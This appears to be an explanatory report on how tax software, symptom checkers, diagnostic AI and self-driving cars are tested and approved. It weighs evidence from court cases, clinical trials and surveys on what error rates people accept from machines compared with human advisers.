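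Tax software must pass an IRS test without errors before it can file returns electronically. For 2025 returns, the IRS's *Assurance Testing System (ATS) Guidelines for Modernized e-File (MeF) Individual Tax Returns* (2025) describes six test cases for the standard individual return, four for non-residents' returns and one each for two other forms. For each case, the developer enters an invented taxpayer's details into the program and sends the resulting return to the IRS.

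The agency's computers then check that each return is in the right format and that its entries follow a set of rules. An IRS employee also compares the calculations with the agency's own answers, according to the IRS's *How tax preparation software is approved for electronic filing*. The developer must correct every rule violation but may resubmit the returns as often as necessary. Once the program passes, the developer can advertise it as approved for electronic filing.

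The IRS publishes the test cases, so a developer can keep adjusting the program until it handles them correctly. A pass is therefore very weak evidence of how often the program would get other returns wrong. Even if the cases were secret and developers had only one attempt, eight cases would be too few to show that a program is reliable, because one that got 30% of returns wrong would still pass about 6% of the time.

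The test is better understood as a check that the program can work with the agency's computers, since most of its stated aims concern formatting, transmission and reducing mathematical errors. Conventional tax software applies fixed rules, so a few well-chosen cases can also provide good evidence about the calculations they cover.

The tests miss many calculations. The IRS acknowledges that the test returns leave out some forms and don't contain every possible condition. Developers choose which forms to support, and if they add one after passing, they test it themselves. When the IRS changes the required data format, it strongly recommends another test but doesn't insist on one. The IRS page *Software Developers*, archived in 2018, requires developers to promptly correct any error that causes the IRS to reject a return. That requirement would not cover an error that produces a plausible return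 with the wrong tax.

The test also doesn't cover how the program gathers facts from the user. Most consumer programs ask a series of questions and fill in the return from the answers, but the test cases supply the facts. A case about GAO's waitress would list her cash tips, but a real waitress might not think of them as income. If the program never asked about them, her return would be wrong even if the calculations were correct. A program might also ask how many children she has without asking where they live. GAO's preparers made their most expensive errors in gathering facts, not in arithmetic.

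Testing the questions would require people to play taxpayers, as GAO's investigators did. A language model that scored well on returns when given all the facts could still fail such a test. Software vendors commonly guarantee their calculations, but those guarantees don't help a customer who gave an incomplete answer to a badly worded question.

### Blaming the software in court

Courts usually hold the taxpayer responsible for errors made with tax software. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012), two people had sold their home in April 2006 and bought a property with two houses in March 2009. Each claimed an $8,000 credit for first-time buyers. The credit was only for people who had not owned a main home in the previous three years, so they had bought about six weeks too early. They blamed the tax program TurboTax.

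The judge upheld a penalty of $1,600 for each of them. They had not shown what they typed or what instructions the program gave, so the court couldn't tell whether the program was at fault. The judge also thought TurboTax was unlikely to produce a result contrary to the law if the user followed its instructions. The IRS's acceptance test offers little support for that belief, because it doesn't examine the instructions. The judge didn't decide what would happen if a taxpayer proved that the program or its instructions were wrong.

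Judges often repeat a line from *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000) that tax software is "only as good as the information one inputs into it". TaxProf Blog's *Tax Court Rejects Geithner Defense* (2010) describes a case from that year in which a taxpayer argued that Timothy Geithner, then Secretary of the Treasury, had also made mistakes with TurboTax. The court replied that misusing the program, even by accident, was no defence.

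A careful user can sometimes avoid the penalty. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Olsen v. Comm'r* (2011), a patent attorney had to report his wife's interest from a family trust on a form he had never seen. He bought a more advanced version of his software and entered the trust's name and tax number correctly, but made a mistake that kept the interest off the return. He then reviewed the return and ran the program's checks without noticing the mistake. The judge cancelled the $1,859 penalty because he had tried to get the return right and the slip was isolated. The decision is not a precedent, and Marr (2013), in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software*, argued that it was wrong. Another couple blamed a software feature for an excessive mortgage deduction but lost because they had not reviewed their return, according to Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense*.

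In a 2025 case, the IRS argued that a software malfunction could never excuse a failure to file. Gray Reed's *Tax Court Ruling Could Impact AI Software Tax Reporting* (2025) reports that the court rejected this argument. The taxpayer, a car auction company in Arizona, still lost. It had bought software to help report large cash payments, but in 2016 it filed 116 reports and missed at least 266. According to Journal of Accountancy's *LLC lacks reasonable cause for information-reporting failures*, the company could not show that the software had malfunctioned or that it had adequate controls of its own. It had recorded 212 such reports in 2014, so the court thought the drop should have made it suspicious. The penalties totaled $118,140.

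Taxpayers who rely on a human adviser have a better-established defence. They generally have to show that the adviser was competent, that they gave the adviser the necessary and accurate information, and that they followed the advice in good faith. Current Federal Tax Developments' *Tax Court Sustains Accuracy-Related Penalties* (2025) discusses a case in which this defence failed, while Federal Tax Procedure (2026) reports that it succeeded in February 2026 for a couple who had relied on a large firm of research credit specialists. Six months later, the court upheld a $2,211 penalty against another couple, who had let TurboTax carry forward an old tax credit for years and had no records showing where it came from. Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Perpetual Burden of Carryover Substantiation* (2026) notes that the court did not consider the software a professional tax adviser.

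An accountant's client and a user of tax software could therefore supply the same accurate facts and receive the same wrong advice, but only the client would have a settled defence. This difference is fair if the program only adds up what the user types, since an accountant should notice when something is missing, but it is harder to justify when the program selects the questions and determines which rules apply.

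Gray Reed also asks whether a taxpayer can rely on an accountant who used AI, but leaves the question to a future case. Someone who relied on a language model assistant alone would have to persuade a court that the assistant was more like an adviser than like TurboTax. A saved conversation would at least supply the evidence missing in Morales by showing what the user disclosed and what the assistant asked and recommended. It could also show that the user ignored a warning.

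## How symptom checkers and diagnostic software are approved

A symptom checker is a program that suggests what may be wrong with someone and how soon they need a doctor. A company can offer one to Americans without passing any government test of its advice, whereas tax software has to pass an IRS test before it can file returns. In Britain, the maker of a symptom checker can often declare for itself that the program meets the rules. Regulators in the United States, Britain and the European Union classify much of this software as a medical device, but none sets a maximum error rate for symptom checkers.

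### When advice becomes a medical device

Under US law, a product is a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating or preventing disease. Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026) explains the four conditions for exemption. The software must not analyse scans or signals such as heart tracings. It must work from medical information such as symptoms and test results. It must advise a health professional, and the professional must be able to review the basis of the advice instead of relying mainly on the software.

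Software that advises patients or caregivers fails the third condition, so the FDA considers it a device. The fourth condition reflects the agency's concern about automation bias, people's tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion, which grows when they have little time to think. The FDA is therefore lenient with software that helps a doctor estimate a patient's long-term risk of heart disease, but not with software that predicts a heart problem in the next 24 hours.

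In practice, the FDA leaves most American symptom checkers unregulated. It publishes a list of software that may count as a medical device but poses so little risk that the agency does not intend to enforce its rules. The list includes programs that use a checklist of common symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a professional, and questionnaires that recommend a type of health care facility. The latest dated addition is from 2016, and it isn't clear whether an open-ended conversation with a product such as ChatGPT Health counts as a checklist or a questionnaire. The FDA still oversees programs that calculate insulin doses for diabetic patients. A wrong dose can kill, but so can advice to stay at home with a heart attack, so the worst possible outcome alone does not easily explain why the FDA treats the two kinds of software differently.

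If the FDA did enforce the rules, the evidence required would depend on the device's class. Makers of most class I devices only have to follow general rules, such as those on registration and manufacturing. Makers of class II devices usually have to show that theirs is as safe and effective as one already on sale, and class III devices need full approval, normally with clinical trials. According to Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026), the FDA withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software on 7 January 2026. Its decision-support guidance still refers developers to a document by an international group of regulators, which has the same title as the withdrawn guidance. That document calls for evidence that the software's output is linked to the condition, that the software processes data correctly, and that the output is accurate in the intended patients,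 but it sets no pass mark.

The EU is stricter. Under Rule 11 of its Medical Device Regulation, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment belongs in class IIa or higher. It moves to class IIb if those decisions could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm. A literal reading would put nearly every symptom checker in class III. In practice, the class depends largely on the purpose the maker declares and what the assessor accepts.

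An independent assessor called a notified body must examine the maker's quality system and technical documents for devices in class IIa and above, with closer scrutiny in the higher classes. Every maker must also evaluate the clinical evidence, and class III devices normally need a clinical investigation of their own. Some symptom checkers registered in class I under the old rules can stay on the market until the end of 2028 without meeting these requirements in full.

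Great Britain still uses a version of those old rules. Its regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), covers symptom checkers in *Appendix 1* to its software guidance. A program that lists every condition matching the user's symptoms in alphabetical order is unlikely to be a medical device, but one that indicates which condition is most likely may be. A symptom checker that is a device belongs in class I unless it allows "direct diagnosis", which puts it in class IIa. If the software is aimed at the public, suggesting a diagnosis may count as allowing direct diagnosis.

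| | United States | European Union | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that ranks likely conditions | A device, but the FDA doesn't enforce the rules for simple checklists | Class IIa or higher | Class I, or IIa if it allows direct diagnosis |
| Program that only tells the user where to go for care | Rules not enforced for simple questionnaires | Usually class IIa or higher | Unlikely to be a device |
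| Outside review before sale | None for programs on the FDA's list | Notified body | Approved body for class IIa, none for class I |
| Maximum error rate | None | None | None |

The British rules are lightest for advice about whether to go to hospital, where a mistake may matter most. Someone with chest pain can survive without knowing the name of their condition, but may die if they aren't told to go to hospital.

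The rules require a device's benefits to outweigh its risks, but they don't set a tolerable error rate. Under the EU regulation, manufacturers must specify and justify how much clinical evidence is enough, and makers of diagnostic devices must state their devices' limits of accuracy. The EU's AI Act will add a similar duty to declare accuracy once its rules for medical devices take effect. The manufacturer therefore proposes how much error is acceptable, and for class I devices nobody outside the company has to agree before the software goes on sale.

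### A decade of symptom checker audits

Most of what is known about the accuracy of symptom checkers comes from researchers, who usually test them on vignettes. Semigran, Linder and colleagues published the first large audit in the *BMJ* in 2015. They tested 23 symptom checkers on 45 vignettes. A third of the vignettes described emergencies, a third described problems that needed a doctor less urgently, and a third described problems suitable for self-care. The programs listed the right diagnosis first 34% of the time and among their first 20 suggestions 58% of the time. Their advice on where to seek care was right in 57% of cases.

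The programs gave the right advice for 80% of emergencies, 55% of less urgent cases and 33% of cases suitable for self-care, so their mistakes were mostly overcautious. The overall figure of 57% depends on the researchers' even mix of these cases. If 5% of real users had an emergency, 35% needed a doctor less urgently and 60% could look after themselves, the same programs would be right 43% of the time.

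The researchers later gave the vignettes to doctors, who listed the right diagnosis first 72% of the time. That is a demanding comparison for a program that people often consult when deciding whether to see a doctor.

Schmieding, Kopka and colleagues repeated the triage test in 2020 with 22 symptom checkers. Median accuracy was little changed, at 56% compared with 59% five years earlier, but under-triage made up a larger share of the errors. In 2015 the programs made 2.8 over-triage errors for every under-triage error. By 2020 under-triage was nearly as common as over-triage, and the programs missed more than 40% of emergencies.

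Systematic reviews have found large differences between products. Wallace and colleagues reported in 2022 that the first diagnosis was right in 19% to 38% of cases across the studies they reviewed, and the triage advice in 49% to 90%. In a 2025 review of 19 studies, Kopka and colleagues found that symptom checkers' triage accuracy ranged from 11.5% to 90%, while ordinary people deciding for themselves scored between 47% and 62%. Some symptom checkers would therefore improve their users' decisions and others would make them worse, and a buyer can't tell which from a product being legally on sale.

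Vignettes probably make the programs look more accurate than they are, because the person entering the symptoms has a tidy description and knows which details matter. They can also make the programs look less accurate, because a short case may not include information the program asks for, and the tester then has to guess or leave the answer blank.

### How telephone lines check their calls

Before symptom checkers, people who weren't sure whether to see a doctor could phone a nurse. Many still do, and the managers of these phone lines check quality mainly by listening to recorded calls. Most call handlers on England's NHS 111 line are trained advisers without a clinical qualification. Auditors regularly score a sample of each adviser's calls on whether the adviser asked the questions properly, followed up unclear answers and reached the outcome the answers called for.

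The pass mark for such an audit is a share of the points on the scoring sheet, not the share of callers who got the right advice. An adviser could follow every step and still send someone to the wrong place because the questions were poor. An adviser could also give excellent advice and lose points for being brusque. The samples are also small. If an adviser gives unsafe advice on 3% of calls and an auditor listens to five calls a month, the auditor will hear no unsafe advice in 86% of months. If the adviser gives unsafe advice on 6% of calls, the auditor will still hear none in 73% of months.

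Services find it easier to set numerical targets for speed. For years the NHS expected its phone line to answer 95% of calls within 60 seconds and fewer than 5% of callers to hang up before anyone answered.

In 2011, Huibers and colleagues reviewed research on the safety of out-of-hours telephone triage. Studies of real calls found safe triage for 97% of all patients and 89% of those with urgent problems. Studies in which researchers posed as high-risk patients found safe triage for only 46%. Part of the gap must arise because the researchers deliberately chose dangerous cases. Reviewers of real calls may also judge more leniently, or may never learn what the caller failed to mention.

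In 1998, Lattimer and colleagues reported a trial in England of more than 14,000 out-of-hours calls, which went either to the usual doctors' service or to one in which nurses took the calls first. The nurses dealt with half of their calls without involving a doctor. Deaths within a week, emergency admissions and visits to emergency departments were statistically equivalent in the two groups. The trial compared the nurse service with what callers would otherwise have had, so nobody had to agree on how many wrong answers a nurse may give.

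### An eye test with targets set in advance

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system allowed to make a diagnosis without a doctor reading the image. It looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software either recommends seeing an eye specialist or reports that it has found no more than mild disease.

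*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) tested software for detecting diabetic eye disease on 900 people with diabetes at ten practices. The reference diagnoses came from expert graders, who had better photographs than the software did, as well as a retinal scan. Of the 819 people with usable results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software detected 173 of them. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621. After a statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the published targets of 85% and 82.5%.

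The trial had to rule out a sensitivity below 75% and a specificity below 77.5%. The targets of 85% and 82.5%, often described as minimums, were the results the researchers assumed when calculating how many patients they needed. With 198 affected patients, an observed sensitivity of about 81% would have been enough to pass. To show with the same statistical confidence that sensitivity exceeded 85%, the software would have had to find about 179 of those patients. It would have failed, because the confidence interval for its sensitivity started at 81.8%.

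The FDA's decision summary, which appears in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, attributes the targets to "anticipated enrollment numbers and prespecified regulatory requirements". *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2024) instead gives the thresholds for clearance as 80% for both sensitivity and specificity. It attributes them to a Delphi process led by the FDA, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and can revise their views after seeing those of others. Allowing a margin of 5 points for sensitivity and 2.5 for specificity gives 75% and 77.5%, the same levels the 2018 trial had to rule out, so the two accounts agree on the minimums despite giving different targets.

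Neither explanation includes a comparison of the harm of a missed case with the harm of a needless referral. Still, the floor looks reasonable compared with the alternatives. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists who examined eyes in person found 33%, 34% and 73% of the cases that the same kind of expert grading identified, and fewer than half of people with diabetes had the recommended eye examinations.

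The researchers also counted the most dangerous misses separately. The photographs showed sight-threatening disease in 38 patients, and the software found 37 of them. Another 33 patients got no result because their pictures were too poor, and ten of these had more than mild disease. The FDA's instructions call for retesting or referring such patients, so an unusable picture should not lead to false reassurance. The tradeoff was 65 false alarms, more than a quarter of all the people the software flagged.

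The FDA put retinal diagnostic software in class II and required makers to report sensitivity, specificity and the reliability of positive and negative results, each with a confidence interval. The regulation sets no minimum for any of these measures, so it does not require later products to meet the targets.

Researchers have nevertheless begun to use the numbers from the eye trial as standards for other software. *Simple, Mobile-based Artificial Intelligence Algorithm in the detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*, a study of a similar eye test, describes 85% and 82.5% as cut-offs mandated by the FDA. *AI safety evaluation in an underrepresented population* uses the trial as the basis for a benchmark of 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity for software that looks for hazards in patients' messages. The trial is a poor basis for that benchmark because missed hazards in messages can be much more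 urgent. A patient whose retinopathy the software misses will usually have another test in a year, and most will not lose their sight in the meantime, but a patient who writes to a clinic about crushing chest pain may need treatment within hours.

### A home HIV test that missed its benchmark

The FDA also had a numerical standard when it considered the OraQuick In-Home HIV Test in 2012, but it approved the test even though the test fell short of that standard. Users swab their gums, put the swab in a tube of liquid and read the result 20 to 40 minutes later. Professionals already used a version of the test, and the question was how well untrained people would use it by themselves.

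*First rapid over-the-counter home HIV test given OK* reports that the test's specificity in the company's trial was 99.98%, or one false positive in 5,000 uninfected users. Sensitivity was only 92.98% (confidence interval 86.64% to 96.92%), which corresponds to eight missed infections among 114 infected people.

POZ, a magazine for people with HIV, reported that the FDA's Blood Products Advisory Committee had historically required 95%, and that the agency's presenters were particularly worried about the lower end of the interval. For the whole interval to lie above 95%, the test could have missed only one of the 114. At the observed sensitivity, the FDA expected about 3,800 false negatives a year, and about 7,000 if the true sensitivity was at the bottom of the interval.

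The committee met in May 2012. According to the manufacturer, OraSure Technologies (2012), the FDA asked the members whether the projected benefits outweighed the risk of false results, and whether the data gave reasonable assurance that the test was safe and effective. The members voted yes to both, 17 to 0. Malone noted in *Clinical Laboratory News* that the result surprised some observers. The committee had heard impassioned testimony from doctors and HIV campaigners, and had also seen the FDA's own analysis of the risks.

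According to POZ, that analysis predicted that the test would identify about 45,000 infections. RAPS, a professional body for regulatory specialists, reported an estimate that the test could prevent up to 4,000 new infections a year, because people who know they have HIV can take steps to avoid passing it on.

Whether the home test increases the number of infections found depends mainly on what its users would otherwise have done. Suppose that 1,000 infected people use the home test, which finds 930 of them, and that a professional test would find 99%. If all of them would otherwise have gone to a clinic, the home test finds 60 fewer infections. If half would otherwise have gone untested, clinics would have found only 495, so the home test finds 435 more. The home test finds more infections unless more than 94% of its infected users would have gone to a clinic anyway.

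This calculation leaves out the harm of false reassurance. Someone with a false negative may put off a proper test or stop taking precautions, and may be worse off than someone who never tested. But even if each of the 70 false negatives cancelled out one correct diagnosis, the home test would still be ahead by 365 correct diagnoses when half its users had no alternative.

There was some evidence that many of them didn't. Scientific American's *Over-the-counter OraQuick HIV test* reported that 41% of the participants who were found to have HIV in the trial had never been tested before. But people who volunteer for a trial may differ from people who buy a kit in a pharmacy, and the forecast of 45,000 also required a guess at how many kits would sell. The trial could measure the test's sensitivity, but not who would buy the kit or how many people would.

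### A floor and a net benefit can disagree

A minimum performance standard covers only the test itself. A company knows in advance what it has to achieve, and an outsider can check whether it did. A judgement of net benefit also considers who will use the test, what they would have done without it and what they do with the result. This is closer to what patients care about, but it depends on forecasts that may prove wrong after the product is on sale.

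A strict minimum for accuracy would have kept the home HIV test off the market, although the test would probably have found many infections that clinics missed. A diagnostic tool can also meet an accuracy standard and do little good. Fenton and colleagues found in 2007 that after American clinics adopted an FDA-approved program to help radiologists read mammograms, false alarms and biopsies increased, but cancer detection didn't clearly improve. The program had looked accurate in the studies behind its approval, but those studies hadn't captured how radiologists would use it in ordinary practice.

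The 2024 eye trial used both approaches. Abràmoff and colleagues, several of whom had ties to the manufacturer, tested a version of the software for a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina. Its sensitivity was 81.5% per patient, lower than the original's 87.2% but still above the 75% minimum. The researchers argued that because more clinics could afford the camera, the less accurate version might find more patients overall.

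One formula for comparing diagnostic tests multiplies sensitivity by the share of tests that give a result and the share of patients who have access to the test. Leaving out access, the original version scores 0.872 × 0.961, or 0.838, and the handheld version scores 0.815 × 0.958, or 0.781. The handheld version therefore finds more patients if it reaches at least about 7% more people. That seems achievable, but the formula counts only the patients found and ignores those who would have had the better test and now get a false all-clear from the cheaper one.

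The result also depends heavily on the reference standard, the expert diagnoses against which the software is judged. When experts graded the same handheld photographs, the software identified 97.3% of the eyes they considered diseased. When they had wider photographs and a retinal scan, it identified only 79.6%. A company that could choose its own reference standard could therefore pick one that helped its software meet the required minimum.

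Without a minimum accuracy requirement, the access argument would justify very poor tests. A version that found only 40% of the affected patients it tested would find as many as the original if it reached 2.2 times as many people, but it would wrongly reassure more than half of them.

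## Whether machines should be allowed fewer errors than people

Developers largely choose the accuracy targets for medical AI themselves, according to *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* (2026), and it is often unclear whether they considered what patients and doctors want. For the study, Arvidsson, Widén and colleagues mailed a questionnaire in 2025 to random samples of 500 physicians and 500 members of the public in Sweden, and 45% of the physicians and 31% of the public replied. The questionnaire described three medical tasks and how well people perform them, then asked how many cases respondents would allow an AI to miss or refer unnecessarily. The table shows the answers for patients with chest pain.

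| | Emergencies referred, out of 100 | Needless referrals, out of 100 other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's record | 84 | 66 |
| Physicians' limit for an AI | 95 | 50 |
| Public's limit for an AI | 100 | 50 |

The other two tasks were assessing sore throats and detecting heart attacks on ECGs. Both groups again wanted the AI to be more accurate than people.

Specialists also set high standards. In *A survey of clinicians on the use of artificial intelligence*, which covered eye, skin and imaging specialists, 64% wanted AI that screens for disease to outperform the average specialist, and 80% wanted the same of AI that helps specialists make a diagnosis. They may be stricter about the second kind, even though a specialist is there to catch its mistakes, because specialists gain little from advice that is worse than their own judgement. In *Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence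 in Dermatology*, 30% of Australian dermatologists said an AI's error rate must match that of the best dermatologist.

These answers don't prove a double standard, because the Swedish study compared the error rate people would tolerate from an AI with nurses' actual error rate. The respondents might want nurses to miss fewer emergencies too. Emergency doctors, after all, wanted far fewer missed cardiac events than their college considered realistic.

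A hospital in Copenhagen had begun using an AI program to diagnose knee osteoarthritis, and the program misjudged its first patient. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, asked the radiology staff how often people, and then AI, may make mistakes in this work. The average answers were 11.3% for people and 6.8% for AI. These averages come from only 44 people, including secretaries, and leave out one person who would have accepted 30% from people and 80% from AI. Including that person would have changed the averages to 11.7% and 8.4%.

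In earlier tests, human readers disagreed with experts on 10% to 14% of knees, and the AI program had an error rate of 13%. The staff's limit for people was therefore close to what people achieve. Neither the program nor the human readers would have met the staff's limit for AI.

Other research suggests that the double standard depends on how researchers ask about it. Swedish women interviewed for *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography* were much more willing to forgive a radiologist than an AI for missing a cancer, because they saw mistakes as human. But in *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, patients with an eye disease ranked different ways of making treatment decisions. They cared far more about the error rate, and about whether anyone checked the result, than about whether a person or an AI decided. Asking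 respondents to set separate limits for people and AI may itself suggest that the limits should differ.

### What the surveys can't tell us

The Swedish respondents wanted fewer misses and fewer false alarms. They wanted an AI to catch every emergency and still spare half of the other patients a referral, and apparently didn't have to trade one for the other. Arvidsson points out in the University of Gothenburg's *AI must outperform physicians* that an AI could avoid every miss by declaring all patients ill, but it would then be useless for identifying healthy ones. The trade-off can be large. In *External validation of an artificial intelligence–based ECG algorithm*, at a setting that caught about 97.5% of heart attacks, an AI program could rule one out in only 14% to 19% of patients.

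The respondents at least knew how well the nurse performed, so they had something to compare the system with. But until a system that accurate exists, anyone who insists on 100% is also choosing to have patients rely on a nurse who misses 16 emergencies in 100.

People's opinions of machine advice may also differ from how they act on it. In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed 138 radiologists and 127 other physicians chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI. Radiologists who were told this rated the advice lower. However, the label did not significantly affect their diagnostic accuracy, and the researchers found no sign that it made them less willing to follow the advice.

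The University of Michigan's *Patients willing to accept AI as long as doctor is nearby* describes an experiment in which 3,000 US adults chose between pairs of medical visits that used AI. The AI's accuracy influenced their choices more than anything else, including whether a clinician was present. Choosing between visits is closer to a real decision than naming a percentage, but the visits were hypothetical.

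The error rate people call acceptable in a survey is therefore weak evidence of when they would stop using an assistant. It may better predict how they would react to news of a mistake.

### Arguments for a stricter limit

A doctor who wrongly believes that two drugs are safe together endangers their own patients, but a popular assistant that makes the same mistake could endanger everyone who asks it about those drugs. Two of the women in the mammography study raised this worry about AI.

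People and machines with the same average error rate would be expected to give the same number of wrong answers, but their worst cases could be very different. Suppose people ask a million questions, and each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the total will almost certainly be between 9,700 and 10,300. If instead all the answers depend on one fact, which the assistant has a 1% chance of getting wrong, the expected number of errors is still 10,000, but the actual number will be either zero or a million. A million errors at once could do more than 100 times as much harm as 10,000, for example by sending crowds of healthy people to the same hospitals.

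A shared weakness can affect a whole fleet of self-driving cars. *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* (Slotkin, 2026) describes a power cut that put out traffic lights across a third of San Francisco. Cars operated by Waymo, a robotaxi company, sometimes asked remote staff for confirmation before crossing a dark junction. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer, and cars stopped in the road, several at the same junctions, though nobody was hurt.

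A lower average error rate is poor protection against errors that repeat across users. An assistant that is wrong only 0.5% of the time can still be wrong about a common drug every time someone asks. Monitoring and a quick way to switch off a faulty feature would do more to limit the damage.

Shared errors also make second opinions less useful. If two advisers are each wrong with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between their errors, the chance that both are wrong is

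*p*² + *rp*(1 − *p*)

If two advisers are each wrong 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both are wrong on 1% of questions. If the correlation between their errors is 0.5, both are wrong on 5.5%, and if they always make the same errors, both are wrong on 10%. Assistants from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their errors could well be correlated. At a correlation of 0.5, each assistant would have to be wrong only about 2% of the time for both to be wrong as rarely as two independent advisers who are each wrong 10% of the time.

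This is the best argument for a lower error rate, but it applies only when people would otherwise have got an independent second opinion. Most questions probably never get one. Doctors' errors are also correlated, because doctors learn from the same textbooks and often see a colleague's conclusion before reaching their own. In the X-ray experiment, each physician received wrong advice on two of the eight cases, and 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other physicians got both of those cases wrong. The mistakes of a doctor and an assistant working separately might be less alike than those of two doctors.

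Assistants can also write as fluently when they are wrong as when they are right, whereas a caller may hear an unsure nurse hesitate. Gaube and colleagues note that automated advice usually doesn't indicate uncertainty, and that people are more likely to follow sensible advice when it does. But confident people can mislead too, and the wrong advice in the experiment did similar damage under either label. Getting assistants to indicate when they are unsure would address the problem more directly than a stricter limit on errors.

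A regulator can suspend a careless doctor but not an AI assistant, though it may be able to fine the company behind it or order the product withdrawn, which would stop every copy at once. The threat of discipline doesn't explain why people tolerate honest mistakes, since a doctor who makes a reasonable error usually keeps practising. Lenskjold and colleagues suggest that staff forgive human colleagues partly because they like them. This may explain why an AI's mistake draws a stronger reaction, but a wrong diagnosis does the patient the same harm whether a person or a machine made it.

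### Arguments for an equal or looser limit

Some people who consult an assistant would otherwise get no advice. *Acceptable accuracy for medical AI* points out that even a modestly accurate system can be useful if it widens access to care or eases the workload. The FDA approved the home HIV test on similar grounds, although the test missed more infections than the agency's usual standard allowed.

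But a company can't easily restrict an assistant to people who have no alternative. Some users would otherwise have phoned a nurse, and a looser error limit could give them worse advice. People without a doctor might also reasonably object to a lower standard, especially if the assistant becomes an excuse for not opening a clinic.

Consistency is another possible advantage. Lenskjold and colleagues note that the knee program doesn't get tired and gives the same result for the same image every time. An AI that was only as good as the average doctor could help patients whose doctors are well below average. But it would harm patients with better doctors if it replaced those doctors, and a patient who asked again after a wrong answer would get the same one. Language model assistants have less of this advantage because their answers can vary.

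A developer can also correct every copy of a program at once, while new medical guidance has to reach doctors individually. But someone has to notice the error first, and the correction may introduce others. Regulation can slow corrections too. According to Lenskjold and colleagues, medical AI that the FDA has approved is usually "locked", so it can't learn from its mistakes. Fast correction is a good reason to tolerate more errors only if the developer finds the errors quickly and tests the new version.

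The remaining argument is that people are harmed while they wait for a better system. Lenskjold and colleagues expect a shortage of radiologists, and their department used AI for simple knee images so radiologists could concentrate on harder scans. They conclude that AI need not have a lower error rate than people if it maintains a reasonable standard and helps short-staffed departments. The critics' best reply is that a system can become hard to remove once a department depends on it, even if its errors turn out worse than expected.

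### How safe a driverless car has to be

The debate about waiting is furthest along for self-driving cars, where researchers can compare machines and people on the same roads. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes per mile than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes. The 68% figure is based on 64 crashes in about 50 million miles, or roughly one per 780,000 miles, compared with about one per 250,000 for people.

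The result depends on what counts as a crash. Companies had to report even minor scrapes, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The researchers therefore counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, 22% of the 736 they examined from all companies.

Some people still think that being safer than human drivers is too low a standard for driverless cars. Streetsblog USA makes that complaint in the headline *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). The head of a US road safety association made the opposite complaint in GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, that people expected driverless cars to be "flawless" while accepting the deaths that human drivers cause.

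In a survey described in Security Magazine's *Survey Says Self Driving Cars Should Reduce Traffic Fatalities* (2018), the public wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers. Waymo's cars meet that standard for crashes with injuries, at about five times as safe, but not for all crashes, at about three times. For all crashes, they would meet it in Phoenix, where they had 76% fewer, but not in San Francisco, where they had only 35% fewer. The survey was about deaths, which are much rarer and would take many more miles to compare.

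British respondents were less demanding. Suraci, in *Safety drives public support of automated vehicles*, reports how many of 1,000 people would use a self-driving car at different levels of safety, compared with a competent and careful human driver:

| Safety of the car | Share willing to use it |
|---|---|
| Slightly less safe | 3.7% |
| Equally safe | 36.8% |
| Slightly safer | 56.5% |
| Much safer | About 75% |

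The respondents badly underestimated the danger of human driving. On average, they guessed that 11,402 people had been killed or seriously injured on UK roads in 2023, when the official figure was 29,711. If self-driving cars only reduced the toll to that average guess, they would still prevent more than 60% of these casualties.

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan examined the psychology behind such demands in *How safe is safe enough?* (2021). One of their explanations is illusory superiority, people's tendency to overrate their own abilities. Slotkin similarly argues that nearly all drivers think they are better than average and so compare the car with an idealised version of themselves.

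But most drivers can be safer than average if a few cause many of the crashes. Suppose nine drivers have one crash each over a given period and a tenth has 11. The average is two, so a self-driving car that crashed at that rate would double the risk for nine of the ten. Those nine would have good reason to refuse it, even though switching all ten would leave the total number of crashes unchanged.

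The British government's proposed standard for self-driving cars deals with part of this problem. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes three options that the UK's law reform bodies considered: a car could be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who never causes an accident, or safer overall than the average driver. The department chose the first, which it considers stricter than the average because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or distracted. The law also requires the standard to aim to make the roads safer overall.

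Society expects human drivers to be careful and competent, so holding automated vehicles to that standard is not strictly a double standard. The standard of care for doctors likewise describes good conduct rather than average results. UN News (2026) reports that new international rules also require automated vehicles to drive at least as well as a competent human.

Some respondents to the department's earlier call for evidence wanted a higher standard because careful and competent driving seemed unambitious for a machine. The department replied that nobody had defined a higher standard or shown how to measure it, and that imposing one would delay the safety benefits. Workshop participants in the Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) were more willing to accept the proposed standard once they understood that it was above average. But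 when discussing particular incidents, they often assumed that a careful and competent driver would have avoided them. If a regulator judged every crash this way, it would in practice tolerate almost no crashes.

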